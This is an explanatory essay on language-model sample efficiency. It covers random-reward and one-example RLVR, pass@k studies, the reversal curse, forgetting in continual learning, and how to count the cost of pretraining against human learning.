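In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can favor a habit. Random pushes up and down should cancel out, but clipping, which limits changes in a token's probability to 20 percent, makes them uneven. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, because that would take it above 1, so clipping can stop only its decreases. Over many updates, likely tokens become likelier, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

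However, the effect depends on the model. Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on one problem with correct rewards often failed to help them too. The researchers warn that results from Qwen models alone can mislead, and their warning applies to much of the evidence for small runs.

Another possible explanation is that the Qwen models had seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports an experiment in which models received the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama 3.1 for 3.8 percent. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the Qwen2.5-Math developers acknowledged possible contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make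 the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

The results on the AIME, an annual American math competition, fit that explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

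But memorized test problems can't explain all the gains from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo on sequences of random tokens, again with random rewards. When the tokens came with an instruction to solve the math problem, accuracy on unseen problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, the outcome was very different. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, so random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family under the right conditions. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause an open question, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Under any of these explanations, though, the models already had the ability before the run.

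### Does training add anything the base model lacks?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on a single attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

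With one attempt, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on every math test. On one set of science and math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the model had apparently stopped finding solutions to some others.

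Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models got right. In a set of grade-school problems, the base model got 25 of these right, and for 24 of them it produced at least one valid solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guessing code that passes every test is nearly impossible.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't give models new ways of reasoning. Their evidence supports a narrower claim about how often models find solutions. Someone who solves a problem once in 128 tries, and can't tell which try was right, doesn't know how to solve it in any useful sense. Training that makes the first answer reliable is a real improvement, though it isn't the same as learning from nothing.

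Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the changes from RLVR training that improve accuracy. The training had raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They generated solutions with the base model, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models had different most probable next tokens. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement.

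The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent, which was 35 percent of the improvement from training. But the later choices contributed more, and simple rules didn't reproduce them. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, so the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model tended to. Its accuracy fell to 4.5 percent, because the word helps only when there is something to check.

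So the training taught the model something about when to do what. The phrase "a few decisions" is also a little misleading, because 4 percent of a typical 6,200-token solution is about 250 tokens, and each affects everything after it. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5 percent of the problems, while the base and trained models each solved about 61 percent. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but not quite significant over the base model. Zhang and colleagues say this result doesn't prove that RLVR creates solutions unavailable to the base model.

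### Longer runs

Defenders of RLVR reply that these experiments are too short and too narrow to show its limits. *ProRL* (2025) reports that a small model trained for longer, on more varied tasks, solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In another paper, Yuan and colleagues taught a model simple text operations, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine them. The model then handled longer combinations than it had practiced. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

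Reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues describe a limit of current methods, and suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might overcome it. They also note that reinforcement learning in games such as Go has produced strategies that people didn't know.

A model that fails every attempt researchers can run may still have some chance of success, so neither side can fully settle the matter with pass@k. The results on combined operations are more convincing, because the researchers knew what the model had already learned. But these replies support the claim that RLVR is powerful, not that it is sample-efficient. If new abilities require long runs, a short run on one problem is poor evidence that models can acquire them with little training.

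### A thousand worked solutions

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, can also work with small datasets. In 2023, LIMA turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. The paper suggested that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style. In 2025, LIMO and s1 greatly improved mathematical reasoning with about 800 and 1,000 worked solutions, respectively.

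These examples give a model much more information than a pass-or-fail reward, since a worked solution shows every step. They can also bring in knowledge from outside the model. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions, unlike RLVR, could extend the range of problems a model could solve. The solutions in s1 came from one of Google's reasoning models, so part of its efficiency depends on that model's earlier training. AI companies also still buy expert data in bulk for commercial models, so small datasets haven't removed the demand for large ones.

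### How efficient is a small run?

One-example RLVR is as efficient as learning can be when measured by the number of problems, but much less efficient than a student when measured by the number of attempts, since a student might work through the sail problem twice. Which measure matters depends on the task. Attempts at a math problem take only computing time, and a program can check millions of them. A model couldn't practice this way if it had to run a laboratory experiment or wait for a customer's reaction after each attempt.

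Spreading a run's attempts over all later users, as with pretraining, answers a complaint about the cost of training, but it doesn't show that the model learned quickly. The prompting result is better evidence of fast learning, because one solved problem in the context produced most of the larger Qwen model's improvement without any practice.

More convincing evidence would come from a task the model couldn't have seen in pretraining, with test problems written afterwards and comparisons against random rewards and a good prompt. The researchers would also have to report the number of attempts. The one-problem runs come closest to this on the 2025 AIME, where training on the geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 4.6 to at most 10.8 percent, or about two more problems out of 30.

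## Can learning in context replace learning that lasts?

A model that learns the word "whatpu" from a prompt loses it when the conversation ends, while a person who learns it from one sentence may still know it next week. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new long-term memories. Critics argue that few-shot learning is a lesser achievement in a model than in a person, even when the test scores are equal, because people build on what they learned yesterday. Reinforcement learning on a single problem changes a model permanently, but the geometry run took two million attempts. The critics want learning that is both fast and lasting. Researchers call the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing earlier ones "continual learning".

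### The reversal curse

Fine-tuning a model on a lesson is the obvious way to make it last, but Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact this way and still be unable to recall it in the reverse direction. They invented facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 versions of each. The model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked questions such as who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but gave the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name.

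They found the same failure in the other direction. After training on sentences that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", GPT-3 could never name the director. It gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. The 30 differently worded versions didn't help because they all put the name first.

A likely reason is that a sentence starting with the description trains the model to produce the name after the description, but not the description after the name. The training method seems to matter. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama got zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) also trained models on text with the word order reversed,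 and these models did much better on reversals.

Models handle the reversal easily when the sentence is in the prompt, so the failure isn't one of logic. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. The model almost always got the celebrity reversals right when the facts were in its prompt and almost always got them wrong after fine-tuning.

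The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, since it only had to choose among four names and was almost always wrong. Fine-tuning had trained it to produce some of the wrong names, and it tended to choose those whatever the question was. The celebrity test therefore exaggerates the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. In-context learning also did better on the other tests, but by less. These included comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), simple syllogisms, and a made-up hierarchy of 110 categories. On the hierarchy, the fine-tuned model did better than chance even on reversals, perhaps because related facts supported the same answer. Both methods had trouble when the model was given only the larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else.

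Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two. They gave a model the facts in its context and had it generate rewordings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as the model with the facts in its prompt, and better on some other tests. Because the model generated the extra data, the method needs more computation but no new experience. But someone has to anticipate which inferences will be useful, and the researchers' instructions included examples of reversals.

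### People and models learning the same ranking

Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Roosevelt, Presley, Kennedy. Learners saw only true-or-false questions about neighbors in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln is better than Einstein, with each pair of names always in the same order. The test then covered every pair in both orders. Of its 40 questions, 32 were new and required reversing a comparison or combining several.

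The 72 participants went through the training questions 20 times. The researchers kept only the 54 who had learned them well, which somewhat favors people in the comparison. They also fine-tuned three open models of about 70 billion parameters for 75 repetitions, and separately tested the same models with the questions and answers in their context.

In-context learning was the fastest, passing 90 percent accuracy on the training questions within two repetitions. People needed ten on average and fine-tuning took 35, although the speed of fine-tuning depends on its settings. On the test, people got 86 to 90 percent right and the fine-tuned models 73 to 79 percent. The models' average includes the eight training questions, which they answered perfectly. On reversed questions, the fine-tuned models did no better than chance.

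The models did better with all the training questions in context than after fine-tuning, but still worse than people, even when the models could reason before answering. They also made more mistakes combining comparisons when the ranking went against expectations by putting Presley above Einstein.

Unlike the models, 37 of the 54 people kept the whole ranking in mind during the test, by their own account. They scored about 10 points higher than the other 17 and answered faster. When Han and McClelland put the finished ranking into the prompt of one model, Llama 3.1, it answered almost perfectly. When they gave it only the training questions relevant to each test question, it did about as well as the people who hadn't formed a ranking. So the model could match people once someone else had organized or selected the material.

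The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and a newer one might well write out the ranking before answering. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the bare questions, without the self-written inferences that helped in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. And the people took the test after a short break for arithmetic, so the study shows that they could use what they had learned after a few minutes, but it didn't test whether they would remember it months later.

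### What it costs to store a fact

A model can use a fact stated in one sentence of its prompt. Storing the fact in its weights takes more text, and the variety of that text matters more than the amount. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6 percent when trained on five per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled.

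Repeating a single biography did not replace training on varied ones. A larger model that had seen each person's single biography 1,350 times could recite the text but answered very few questions about it. The researchers used probes to find out why. When every biography lists the facts in the same order, a model can learn to predict the employer from the preceding sentences without connecting it to the person's name. A probe applied right after the name could identify the employer only about 2 percent of the time, compared with almost every time after training on five varied biographies per person.

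Varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography. A model therefore seems to learn a general way of storing facts, which makes later facts easier to learn. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) found a similar benefit when teaching pretrained models about recent news. Every model tested became more accurate as the number of paraphrases grew.

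Five or even 30 versions of a sentence aren't many, especially since a model can write them. The harder problem is that the same weights store many different things, so training on new data can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn* (Transformer, 2026).

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting by teaching twenty invented facts, one after another, to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The researchers might ask the model to repeat the fact, or to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

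They compared several ways of teaching the model a fact. One repeated the statement in two formats. Another used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. A third was distillation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its prompt and a "student" copy, without the fact, learns to match the teacher's predictions. This is the most direct way to move a lesson from the context into the weights. The table shows how many questions about the first 19 facts the model could still answer after learning the twentieth.

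| Method | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on answers the student wrote | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

Even with the best method, the model lost more than half the answers after learning only twenty sentences. The original model got 91 percent right when the fact was in its prompt, though the marking was more lenient.

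Whether the model retained a fact depended mainly on how the researchers taught it later facts. In a separate experiment, they taught it one fact and then ten more. The model still answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the first fact correctly when they taught the ten with varied examples, but only 8 or 9 percent when they used repeated statements. How they had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Training on one repeated sentence apparently damages what the weights already hold more than training on varied examples does.

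Some of the "forgotten" facts were still there in a weaker form. When the model that had been trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still gave the original sentence a higher probability than before training. The median increase in log probability was 69 percent of what it had been right after training. So part of the loss is in the ability to use the fact.

Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data in with the new. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, a method called LoRA. Transformer compares LoRA to a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for a changed recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. O'Neill and colleagues used LoRA for their main tests and still saw heavy forgetting, because they merged each new set of weights into the model before teaching the next fact. Pushing the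 updates to overlap less made little difference.

### Fast and slow learning in people

People often forget what they learn from a few examples, but the objection depends on their keeping it. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, argue that people also combine a fast learning process with a slow one. They liken the fast process to in-context learning and the slow one to learning in the weights. Someone new to chess can learn how the knight moves in a minute, but needs years to develop a feel for complex positions. (The Frank cited here is Michael J. Frank of Brown University, not the Stanford psychologist who estimated how much language children hear.)

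They tested the comparison on an effect known from experiments with people. When a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines and long lines, people learn better if the examples are grouped by category, but when the boundary depends on two features at once, they learn better if the examples are mixed. A transformer that learned only by changing its weights always did better with mixed examples, because it forgot the first category while training on the second. A transformer that had practiced on many such tasks could learn a simple rule from its context, and like people, it did better when the examples were grouped.

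The researchers had partly built in that result by grouping the examples in its practice tasks. But existing large language models also did better with grouped examples, on a different task and without extra training. This is better evidence that the two kinds of learning differ in this way.

Russin and colleagues' account also predicts that fast learning in context produces little lasting learning. If a network can already solve a task from its context, it makes few errors, so training barely changes its weights. They cite human studies with the same pattern, in which people remember information less well later if they could hold it in working memory while learning it.

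People can also lose what they learned quickly, but they have both fast and slow learning running all the time. In the usual account, which *Transformer* summarizes, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly while the neocortex changes slowly. A deployed language model normally has only the fast process.

### Can six months of experience fit in a context?

Some optimists think learning in context will be enough, a view Patel describes in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast about learning on the job. New employees often take six months to become useful, which suggests that a job requires learning that no training course provides. But if a model's context could hold six months of experience on the job, the model might not need to change its weights.

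The words alone from six months of work would already nearly fit in a model's context window. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to about 2 million words, and Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take roughly 2 million tokens. This count leaves out everything an employee sees and the long reasoning that models produce while they work.

A model may not be able to use all the material in its context. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) cites several tests in which models overlooked information in their context. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini only an eighth of the documents in their largest datasets, partly because too much text interfered with its answers. In Han and McClelland's study, Llama 3.1 likewise did better with a few relevant questions than with all of them. Patel quotes Amodei's explanation for such problems, which is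 that developers may train models on shorter contexts than users give them. Patel takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't automatically carry over to long ones.

One remedy is to keep the experience outside the model and bring in only what is relevant. In retrieval, a program searches a database and adds the results to the prompt. An agent can also write notes for its next session. In an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel objects to relying on notes. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, fails, and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. However good the notes become, no student gets to practice.

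The analogy is strong for skills that are hard to put into words, but weaker for much office work, because a pretrained model isn't a beginner at writing or programming. A written note that is useless to a novice may be all an experienced musician needs. Patel also complained that a model learns his writing preferences during a session and then loses them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that this was a "Skill Issue", since Patel could do far more to give the model the right tools and context. This is plausible for a writing style, because examples can convey it.

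Patel mainly argues that lessons from use have to be trained back into the model's weights. He estimates that 30 to 50 percent of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users. That work shows what organizations need and where models go wrong, but almost none of it improves the model. He adds that stored context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them generalize.

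The evidence on compression is mixed. The people who turned eight statements into one ranking generalized better, as Patel would expect. But the ranking worked just as well when the researchers wrote it into a prompt, so compression doesn't require a change to the weights. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, models generalized worse after ordinary fine-tuning than with the facts in context.

There is also a tension in Patel's position. He argues that today's training works best on "grindable" tasks, which a model can attempt thousands of times under identical conditions, unlike an election or a court case. But a model that learned on the job would have to learn from experience it can't repeat. To store those lessons in its weights, it would need either much more sample-efficient training than models have now, or to work out each lesson in context first and then train on its own conclusions.

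AI researchers disagree about how hard continual learning is. Amodei said in August 2025 that it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants models that update constantly. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

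Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik propose adding a controller that decides what data a model learns from and whether it learns by watching or by acting, The Indian Express reports in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026). Human engineers make these decisions for current models.

### Writing the context into the weights

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while it is in use, whereas the "sleep" method changed only stored keys and values. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, the model updates a small set of "fast weights" as it reads a prompt, then uses them to process later tokens. It learns by predicting the next token in the prompt, as in pretraining, so no one has to supply answers. Fast weights can partly replace a long context, but what the model learned lasts only if someone saves them after the session.

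Google has built a prototype model, Hope, in which some components change quickly with the immediate context and others change slowly or hardly at all. It predicted text better than a standard transformer in Google's own tests, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer interviewed there, said the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting.

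Another approach is to have the model write its own training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, has a model read a passage, write out its implications, and fine-tune on them. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' method, but here the model is also trained to write more useful material. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model can absorb a stream of text into its weights and answer questions after the text is removed. Its longest streams are 64,000 tokens, about 3 percent of the six months of words in the calculation above.

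Models have also begun to edit their own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights changed some of them after seeing graded answers to practice math problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. But it withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Continual learning also requires gains to accumulate, and these didn't because each session started from the original weights.

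The large commercial models don't seem to learn this way yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that Claude and GPT-4 learn nothing from their conversations, because their weights stay fixed. S&P Global (2026) describes most deployments in the same way. When Claude appears to remember a user, it is looking up saved text. In November 2026, Noeri, a start-up that sells an alternative, still described current models as frozen after training. A recent or unannounced exception is possible, and the Oxford group notes that developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

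Keeping weights fixed does more than avoid forgetting. Transformer points out that hostile users could teach a constantly learning model to be abusive, and Goodhart warns that such a model might behave differently for different customers. Fixed weights also let developers test a model before release and expect the results to hold.

Some smaller companies offer a more controlled version. Trajectory, a start-up, helps businesses collect feedback on an open model and retrain it, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* (2026). Its customers include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. The retrained model keeps what it learned, but this is still fine-tuning on collected feedback, so it isn't evidence that a model can learn something durable from a few examples.

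## How should the cost of pretraining be counted?

Soon after GPT-3's release, its defenders argued that its total sample efficiency was poor but its marginal sample efficiency was good. Some thought it was unclear whether people were more efficient even in total, counting the sights and sounds a person takes in over 20 years.

Critics replied that anyone who counts the extra experience must also count what people learn from it, such as how to walk around a room, which GPT-3 can't do. Defenders answered that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on the variety of data a child gets, so nobody knew how well it would do.

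### Dividing the cost among tasks

A simple formula combines the total and the marginal cost:

cost per task = m + P/n

Here m is the additional data needed to adapt to one task, P is the amount of pretraining data, and n is the number of tasks that share it. Suppose a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood and learns 10,000 skills, so that P/n is 20,000 tokens per skill. A model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens matches this only if 1.5 billion tasks share its pretraining data. The table shows how much the answer depends on n.

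| Tasks that share the model's pretraining | Model's tokens per task | Compared with the person's 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 billion | 150,000 times as many |
| 1 million | 30 million | 1,500 times as many |
| 1.5 billion | 20,000 | the same |

It is hard to imagine 1.5 billion distinct skills, but a popular model can easily have 1.5 billion conversations, so the model matches the person only if repeated uses count as separate tasks. The person's repeated uses should then count too. For someone who uses each of 10,000 skills 1,000 times, P comes to 20 tokens per use, and the model needs 1.5 trillion uses to match that. Whatever the unit, the model needs 150,000 times as many as the person, because its P is 150,000 times as large.

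Pretraining one model takes as many tokens as raising 150,000 people. That may be worthwhile if the model does the work of millions, but only because the model can be copied. If someone could copy a human brain onto a million computers, the amount of education needed per use would fall a millionfold, but the person would not have learned any faster.

Counting only distinct skills avoids this problem, but there is no agreed way to count them. Translating from French and translating from Spanish could be one skill or two. The comparison should still give some credit for breadth, since a large model covers more languages and sciences than any one person, and some of its extra data went into learning them.

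### How much data does pretraining save?

Researchers can measure part of this trade-off directly. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without pretraining. They call this the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

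D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

In one case, a pretrained model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining helped as much as about 300 million more characters of Python would have, or 1,000 times the amount used for fine-tuning. The formula gives about 140 million, so it is only roughly right here. It predicts that pretraining a model ten times larger would replace 2.4 times as much Python, because 10^0.38 is 2.4.

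If 24 billion characters of pretraining text save 300 million characters of Python on one task, about 80 such tasks must share that text before pretraining saves more data than it uses. The formula's lower figure for the savings raises that number to about 170. Extending the formula to a model the size of GPT-3 reduces it to about 7. These estimates assume that the other tasks benefit as much as Python did.

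So pretraining is more efficient than training a new network from scratch for every task, but that doesn't show that either method is efficient by human standards.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to suggest why few-shot learning works. For a model the size of GPT-3, pretraining on text alone would be worth about 370 million characters of Python. Adding 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8, to about a billion. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the formula to models 100 times larger and data sets 100,000 times smaller than they tested, and treats examples in a prompt as if they were fine-tuning data.

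The pretraining text may have contained some Python, which would make transfer look better than it was. The researchers checked by adding a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3 percent of the text. If the text had already contained about that much, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It grew by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the benefit came from the ordinary text.

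Pretraining can also hurt performance. When Python training data was plentiful, the smallest models did better if they started from random weights, and some pretrained models never caught up. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and compare it to an athlete picking up bad habits. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would fix it, and larger models might behave differently.

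### When more pretraining stops helping

The amount of pretraining was not a variable in that formula. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, included it. He took 15 saved versions of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining, and fine-tuned each on small amounts of five kinds of material. He then fitted this formula to the loss:

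L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. G is the "transfer gap", which remains however long pretraining goes on. If G is small, more pretraining can replace a lot of fine-tuning data. If G is large, developers have to collect data for the task itself.

The last column of the table follows from Barnett's fitted values. It shows how much more fine-tuning data the finished model would need for its loss to fall as much as it would with unlimited further pretraining.

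| Fine-tuning material | Transfer gap G | Fine-tuning data that would help as much as unlimited pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 40 times as much |
| Company emails | 0.60 | 3.4 times as much |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.8 times as much |
| Biographies from a fictional world | 2.57 | 1.2 times as much |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 1.1 times as much |

The differences are more reliable than the exact numbers. Changing G for the mathematics papers by one standard error turns the 40 into about 20 or 110. The cat genome has a small gap because most of the genome is unpredictable to the model, so any kind of training helps little.

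The fictional biographies matter most here because nothing in pretraining could have covered their content. For this material, 20 percent more fine-tuning examples would help as much as unlimited pretraining. That supports the critics' view that new knowledge still requires new data. But the results come from one fairly small model fine-tuned on very little data, and Barnett warns against applying them to the largest models.

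Newer studies in other fields also find that the benefit of pretraining depends on how close the new task is to the old ones. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fitted a version of the 2021 formula to models that read heart recordings. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks tested, but transferred less to structural heart disease, which was further from the pretraining material. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that pretraining lowered the loss at every model size, especially in larger models.

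A model that can look things up may also need less pretraining. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) estimates how many pretraining tokens a model saves for each token it retrieves from a database, and finds that retrieval can't compensate when a model has had very little pretraining.

But nearly all these studies measure loss, and a lower loss doesn't reliably predict how well a model will do a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict task performance from loss and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases.

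### Does bought experience count as intelligence?

Some critics think dividing the cost misses the point. Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account a system's priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the tasks. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it required.

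If two players start with the same knowledge and one reaches a given level at an unfamiliar game after 10 rounds while the other needs 10,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition. The slower player doesn't count as any more intelligent if a billion people later use what it learned.

Generalization difficulty keeps a system from earning credit for tasks that only repeat its training. Chollet takes the shortest program that performs best in training and considers how much information must be added to make it pass the test. He divides that amount by the length of the shortest passing program. If that program is 1,000 bits long and 250 of those bits must be added to the training solution, the difficulty is 0.25. If the training solution already passes, the difficulty is zero. Nobody can calculate these lengths exactly for real tasks, so the formula is more a guide to designing tests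 than something to compute.

It isn't obvious how to apply the definition to a model that learns from its prompt. Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" that it produces. In his own example, a neural network's training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. On that reading, pretraining is experience, and trillions of tokens of it make the system look very unintelligent. But a pretrained language model also learns, so it could count as the intelligent system itself. Its knowledge from pretraining would then be priors, which also count against it under the definition.

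Chollet's paper offers a defender some support, however. He separates knowledge about the world from priors about how to learn, and he says a test shouldn't correct for the priors, because they are part of the intelligence being measured. Some of what pretraining produces is of this second kind, such as induction heads, which contain no facts about any subject. On this view, the definition should correct for a model's French vocabulary but not for its general method of using context. Chollet acknowledges that the two kinds are hard to separate, and he was writing about priors that people are born with, whereas a model has to acquire its own from data.

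Chollet offers his definition of intelligence as a useful basis for research and doesn't claim it is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a skeptical dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. People also call someone intelligent for what they can work out with knowledge that took decades to acquire.

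### Are new skills really cheap?

The defence of pretraining assumes that m, the extra cost of each new task, is small. Patel disputes this in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He writes that each new skill requires at least hundreds of human experts to write sample answers, grading instructions and explanations of their reasoning. Companies that supply this data advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic filings for securities regulators.

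He compares this to a student who needs hundreds of professors and a couple of decades of courses to learn to format a document. He argues that even if evolution explained why models need so much pretraining, it wouldn't explain this need for teaching, because an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

This objection is stronger than the one about trillions of tokens, because sharing the pretraining among more skills doesn't remove it. If a new professional skill takes 10 million tokens of expert data, the data needed per skill can't fall below 10 million tokens, however many skills share the pretraining.

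Patel's evidence is about what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs to learn a skill. A company that sells a model to law firms wants it to be right nearly every time, and can spread the expense across all of those firms. The few-shot tests measure more modest learning, such as whether a model can improve at an unfamiliar text game within five attempts. A model could reach a passable level quickly but take much longer to reach a professional one.

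Amodei told Patel that Anthropic trains models on so many tasks to make them generalize, not to cover every skill one at a time. He drew a parallel with early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and didn't generalize well to other text, while GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and did. He remembers giving such a model a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen and watching it continue the pattern, which amounts to a rough linear regression. He expects broader reinforcement learning to bring a similar change.

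If Amodei is right, each additional skill should need less expert data than the one before. Patel says the companies selling this data already earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Sales could rise even if Amodei is right, since developers may be adding more skills or aiming for higher reliability. Figures for the data used per skill at a fixed level of performance would settle the question, but developers don't normally publish them.

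Patel doesn't think the inefficiency makes the models uneconomic. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model only has to do that reading once and can then serve every customer.

### Learning to drive after two decades of pretraining

Defenders reply that slow learning makes fast learning possible, so it is unfair to count only fast learning for people but both kinds for models. Gwern makes the machine-learning version of this argument in an essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, arguing that training on many tasks gives a network informative priors that make its later learning much more sample-efficient.

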